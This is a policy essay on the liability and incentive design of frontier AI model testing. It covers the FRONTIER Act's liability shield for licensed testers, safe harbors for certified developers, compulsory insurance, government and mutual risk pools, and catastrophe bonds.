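Bank regulators keep examiners' ratings secret but publish each large bank's stress test results. An AI law could similarly require the tester, before a model is released, to publish its overall conclusion, the access it had and the number of serious recommendations still open. The tester could share the methods of attack only with the government and the affected developers. Security researchers follow a similar custom with ordinary software, often giving the maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish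 the details.

It would be better for the IVO to write the public summary, because a developer might call a filter "robust with identified opportunities for improvement" when the tester had bypassed it in an afternoon.

### Who can sue the tester

Auditors of company accounts can lose a great deal of money in court. A client can sue its auditor for carelessness. Investors who bought newly issued shares relying on false audited accounts can also sue, but the auditor is not liable if it shows that it investigated reasonably. In most other cases, investors have to prove that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly.

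Colonial Bank failed in 2009 after a large mortgage fraud that its auditor, PwC, had not detected. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over the bank's legal claims and sued PwC. A judge found PwC negligent and in 2018 awarded $625 million in damages. PwC settled for $335 million the following year.

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs far more protection. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, only people who were seriously injured, or whose family members were killed or seriously injured, could sue the IVO for the damage. They would have to prove "willful misconduct" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. That definition would protect careless testers, and most reckless ones, from liability.

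A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue, even if the IVO had deliberately lied about the model. An IVO that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, whatever else it had done. A plaintiff could not demand the IVO's internal documents until a court had considered whether to dismiss the case, and would struggle to show what the IVO knew without them.

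The unlicensed auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework does not get this protection, and so is easier to sue than the reviewer whose job is more important.

#### The case for the shield

A small tester could never pay for a catastrophe. If it earned $2 million from an assessment and faced a $10 billion claim, it would go bankrupt and the victims would get almost nothing. Fear of such a claim might still keep good testers from applying for a licence, and insurers would probably refuse to cover them.

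Something similar happened with credit ratings in 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from certain lawsuits when a company quoted their ratings in the documents for a new security. In response, the agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings. Many securities backed by loans could not go on sale without a rating in the documents, so new sales stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement to include a rating, and the agencies escaped most of the new liability.

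The tester doesn't decide whether to release the model. If it reports a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the developer is the obvious party to sue.

#### The case against it

The shield removes one of the few financial risks of a lenient report. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misstatements in their reports but sets no fine, though other federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency. The main remaining penalty is losing the licence, and a tester with one large client may gain more from keeping that client than from protecting its licence.

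The protection is also one-sided, because it covers claims for harm from a catastrophe but apparently not a developer's claim that a harsh and mistaken report cost it sales. A tester would be almost immune if it wrongly passed a dangerous model, but might have to defend itself against a very rich company if it wrongly failed a safe one. Congress should protect honest reports whether they pass or fail a model, or at least stop developers from suing over a harsh report made in good faith.

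A limit on damages would be a reasonable compromise. In Germany, the auditor of a listed company owes at most €16 million for ordinary carelessness, but there is no limit if it was grossly negligent. An AI law could limit a tester's liability to several times its fee and remove the limit for gross negligence or deliberate lies. The limit need not be high if someone other than the developer appoints the tester, since a tester that doesn't rely on the developer for its contract has much less to gain from leniency.

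### Protecting developers that pass

Some plans would protect the developer as well. An early version of California's SB 813 presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care, and Connecticut's certificate would give a developer some help in court. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable protection.

Supporters see this protection as a fair exchange. A developer that opens its records to a tester and follows the tester's advice should be able to tell a court that it behaved responsibly. A jury may be a poor judge of whether an AI company chose the right filter, and may assume after an accident that the company should have foreseen it. Protection also helps attract developers to a voluntary scheme.

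Developers may not need much more protection from liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that under current American law, they are liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm, and few precautions are well established in a new field.

Protection from liability can also stop a developer from doing more than the certificate requires. Suppose a certified developer could spend another $10 million on a safeguard that reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The expected damage falls by $20 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. A developer that would have to pay for the accident has a reason to buy it, but a fully protected developer would spend the $10 million while other people received the savings. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues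 more generally that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best which ones are worth the cost.

The same comments suggest a narrower way to deal with excessive lawsuits, which is to let developers and their business customers agree by contract who pays if something goes wrong. These contracts could not cover harm to outsiders, such as the victims of an epidemic that a model helped to cause, because outsiders never had a chance to negotiate with the developer. Certificates should therefore protect developers least where outsiders are most at risk. For example, a court could treat a good audit as evidence that the developer took care, without letting it decide the case.

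### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of testers that developers choose and pay. Developers would still choose their insurers, but an insurer that judged a developer too leniently would lose its own money.

Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover, and an insurer thought there was a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year. If better filters halved the chance, it could charge $5 million, so the developer would have a reason to install them. But if the insurer had sent a careless tester and the true chance was 3%, it would collect $10 million a year and pay out an average of $30 million, so it would want to find a better tester quickly.

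An insurer may care more about safety than its clients do. A LawAI post on insurance gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gets only part of the benefit, while a company that insures the whole street gets most of it. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers might pay for research into a weakness that all their models share.

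Insurers have little reason to test AI models if the law seldom makes developers pay for harm, because the insurers then seldom have to pay either. Trout (2024) proposes making developers strictly liable for AI disasters, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. A legal shield for certified developers would weaken their insurers' motive just as it weakens their own.

#### Insurers' reluctance

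Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box".

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes insurers' retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their clients run, or whether the safeguards a client describes exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed good ways to verify their clients' security. If a law forced developers to buy cover tomorrow, insurers might therefore refuse to sell it or base their prices on guesses.

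Licensed testers could supply some of the information insurers lack, so a government doesn't have to choose between testing and insurance. If the insurer chose the tester, the tester would also have a client that wanted to know about bad results before selling the policy.

#### Rare, very large losses

Insurance is harder to rely on for the rare, very large accidents that testing is mainly meant to prevent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. On average, that costs society $100 million a year. An insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion expects to pay only $100,000 a year, a thousandth of that. It will spend far more effort on lawsuits over ordinary fraud, which it expects to see every year. It also can't learn much from experience about accidents this large, because they are so rare.

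Trout proposes that the government insure this part itself. Developers above a computing threshold would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Trout recommends calculating the fee from effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computation. This fee would be easy to collect, but a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as one with none. Discounts for good results from a licensed tester would reward care, as long as the developer hadn't chosen the tester.

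Developers could also share the cost. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making each frontier company partly liable for its rivals' catastrophes, to give them all a financial reason to watch one another. Developers might set up a mutual insurer, owned by its members, as many large American law firms have done. American nuclear operators already share losses in a similar way. Once a plant's private insurance runs out, all operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. If six AI developers contributed $5 billion each, the total would be $30 billion, only 3% of the loss in the example.

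AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising the money from investors instead. A developer would arrange a catastrophe bond through a separate legal entity, which would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay them regular interest for taking the risk. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which could then help pay for the damage. A regulator could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

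Bond investors might accept risks that ordinary insurers refuse, since each could buy a small share. If they traded the bonds, a falling price would also warn AI supervisors, much as market prices warn bank supervisors. But the contract would have to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a court to apply the definition. After a large cyberattack, investigators could spend years arguing about whether the attackers had needed the model's help, and the investors would have a strong incentive to prolong the dispute.
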